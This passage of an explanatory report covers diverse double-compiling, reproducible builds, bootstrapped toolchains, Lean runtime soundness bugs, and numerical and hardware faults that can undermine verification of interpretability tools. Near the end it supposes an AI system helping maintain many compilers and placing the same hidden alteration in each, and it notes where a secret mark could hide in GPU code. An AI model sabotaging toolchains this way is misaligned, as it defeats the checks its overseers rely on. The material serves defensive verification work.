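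The altered Lisp compiler is the most direct test. It could reproduce itself from the clean source, so recompiling it would have raised no suspicion. Comparing the two files revealed extra code to recognise a login program.

The other mismatches had innocent causes. tcc stored certain numbers in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, so the last two held whatever was already in memory. It also mishandled a conversion between number formats, which made some of its instructions longer than necessary. With GCC, the build copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to the documentation. The finished compiler also contained the name of the folder where Wheeler had built it, so he had to reuse that name. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack, and finding the cause in a large compiler can take a long time.

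The GCC experiment showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not check a binary that the public was using. Wheeler had to build a new binary because the Linux distribution Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate its GCC binary. He also chose an old version of GCC, partly because icc could not easily compile several newer ones.

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so someone still has to read the source. An attacker could also put the alteration in one release's source and remove it from the next. If the first release's binary compiles the second, the alteration survives in the second release's binary, and people who read only the second release's source won't find it. Wheeler's remedy is to repeat the comparison for every release before using that release to compile anything.

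### Reproducible builds and very small starting programs

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. People can then confirm that a published binary came from its published source. Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, supports reproducible builds of its whole disk image. The matching exports of the Riemann hypothesis proof gave the same kind of assurance.

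Comparing independent builds of the same source catches a builder that supplies clean source with a doctored binary, and an intruder who tampers with one build server. It does not catch Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same altered compiler gets the same altered file. Detecting that attack requires a second compiler, or a chain of compilers that starts from something small enough to inspect.

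Building such a chain is called bootstrapping. The starting program might only turn pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes. People use it to build a slightly more capable assembler, then a simple compiler, and eventually GCC. In 2023, the GNU Guix project, which develops a Linux distribution, announced a chain that starts from a 357-byte program, small enough for one person to check every instruction by hand. But the chain still ran on an existing Linux kernel, and a prebuilt copy of the programming language Guile controlled the process.

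The Guix chain includes the C compiler of GNU Mes. Its developers built it on three Linux distributions, with three major versions of GCC, and got identical files each time. They later got the same result with tcc. Wheeler calls this the first public use of diverse double-compiling on a binary apart from his own, but considers the added confidence limited. The three distributions share many components, and three versions of GCC are not very different compilers.

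Wheeler also lists *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell*, which Laurent Huberdeau published in January 2026. The toolchain starts from a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Several groups have written shells, so a sceptical tester can repeat the first step with different ones.

### The Lean string-slicing error

Examples of accidental faults below the source code are easier to find than examples of attacks. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The kernel's logic was sound, but there was a fault in Lean's runtime, the code that handles memory, text and other basic operations while a Lean program runs.

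Some Lean functions have two versions, a definition for use in proofs and a faster one for running programs. The two are supposed to agree, but Lean does not require a proof that they do. Ilunga describes a disagreement in a function that extracts a slice of text. When the slice starts at an extremely large position, far beyond the end of the text, the definition returns an empty slice, but the compiled version returned the entire text.

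The false proof applied the function to the text "a truly marvelous proof". Ordinary evaluation gave an empty slice, but the tactic `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adds the result as an axiom, gave the whole text. Together, these results implied that an empty text equalled a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from that contradiction.

Trail of Bits found the error while trying out a new code-review procedure with GPT-5.6. The error was in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers corrected it within five days. The same function also had a memory fault, and they merged a fix for that about three hours after the report.

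A second kernel alone would not have caught the false proof, because the contradiction rested on an added axiom. Listing the axioms would have caught it, since the list included one from `native_decide`. That entry was also easier to interpret than it would have been a year earlier, when Lean covered all such computations with the same general axioms. Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each result would get its own named axiom.

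cmlsharp (2025) reported an earlier error of the same kind in *Array.foldl bug (can prove False with native_decide)*. Adding up the list 1, 2, 3 up to position 5 gave 6 by the definition but 0 in compiled code. Both errors involve positions past the end of the data. Differential testing suits this problem well because the definition supplies the right answer for any input, including extreme ones.

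Another runtime fault was more serious because it reached the official kernel without `native_decide`. The runtime counts the references to each object so it can reuse the memory when the count reaches zero. Selsam found that a specially built proof could overflow the 32-bit counter, and the runtime could then release an object that the kernel was still using. According to the Lean 4.34.0 release notes (Lean, 2026), an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The fix stops the counter from wrapping around.

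Con-leche's soundness proof does not rule out faults like this one, so there is good reason to run con-ron as well. Verified tools other than kernels also depend on the runtime. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that fuzzing the verified compression library exposed bugs, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

Developers can avoid a particular compiler, but they must then trust whatever replaces it. SampCert, a verified library that Amazon uses to add privacy-protecting noise to data, extracts its released code with a custom program instead of passing it through Lean's compiler. Lean therefore lists that extractor in SampCert's trusted base.

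### Numerical libraries under interpretability tools

An interpretability tool usually depends on much more unverified code than a proof checker does. A typical SAE runs on a numerical library, which calls GPU programs to process activations from a model loaded by another library. Even exact arithmetic can go wrong at this level. Lean uses the GMP library for large whole numbers and now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. The auto_LiRPA bug, which caused wrong results in two neural network verifiers, was also in a shared library.

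GPUs round the results of arithmetic, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, which it rounds to 256. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. A latent that fires above 256 would fire only in the second case. GPUs often add in a more precise format, which makes such cases rarer but does not eliminate them.

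Loading the model can also change the result. A matching hash shows that the tester has the right weights file, but not that the program loads it correctly. Some loading libraries rescale the weights into an equivalent form that gives the same outputs but different activations. An SAE trained on one form can then give wrong results on the other, even though the model's text looks normal.

A tester can check for these problems by repeating a sample of the analysis on a CPU with 64-bit arithmetic, and again with a different loading library. It is useful to count how many latents switch between firing and not firing, because a small average difference can hide a few important changes. If the builder supplies its own GPU code to make the tool faster, the tester should also compare it with the standard library's version, because few people read such code and a secret mark would be easy to hide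 there.

### Hardware and shared faults

All of these checks run on hardware that the tester cannot inspect as easily as a file. Thompson warned that a fault in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to detect. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor whose hidden addition could be as small as a single gate, one of a chip's basic switching elements. Wheeler considers diverse double-compiling possible for chips in principle, but chips have no simple equivalent of a bit-for-bit comparison, because real chips have small defects and manufacturers often keep the exact layout secret even from the designers. Running the checks on processors from different manufacturers is more practical, although they may still share designs or suppliers.

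A bootstrapped system also depends on its starting program and on whatever loads that program into memory. A tester can determine what a 357-byte starting program should do by reading it by hand, but still needs a trustworthy way to display the bytes and to confirm that the machine runs those same bytes.

Finally, diverse double-compiling fails if both compilers contain the same alteration, which is more likely if one AI system helps maintain many compilers. An archived compiler that predates the system is a sensible choice for T, because the system cannot have altered it as long as the archive is intact.
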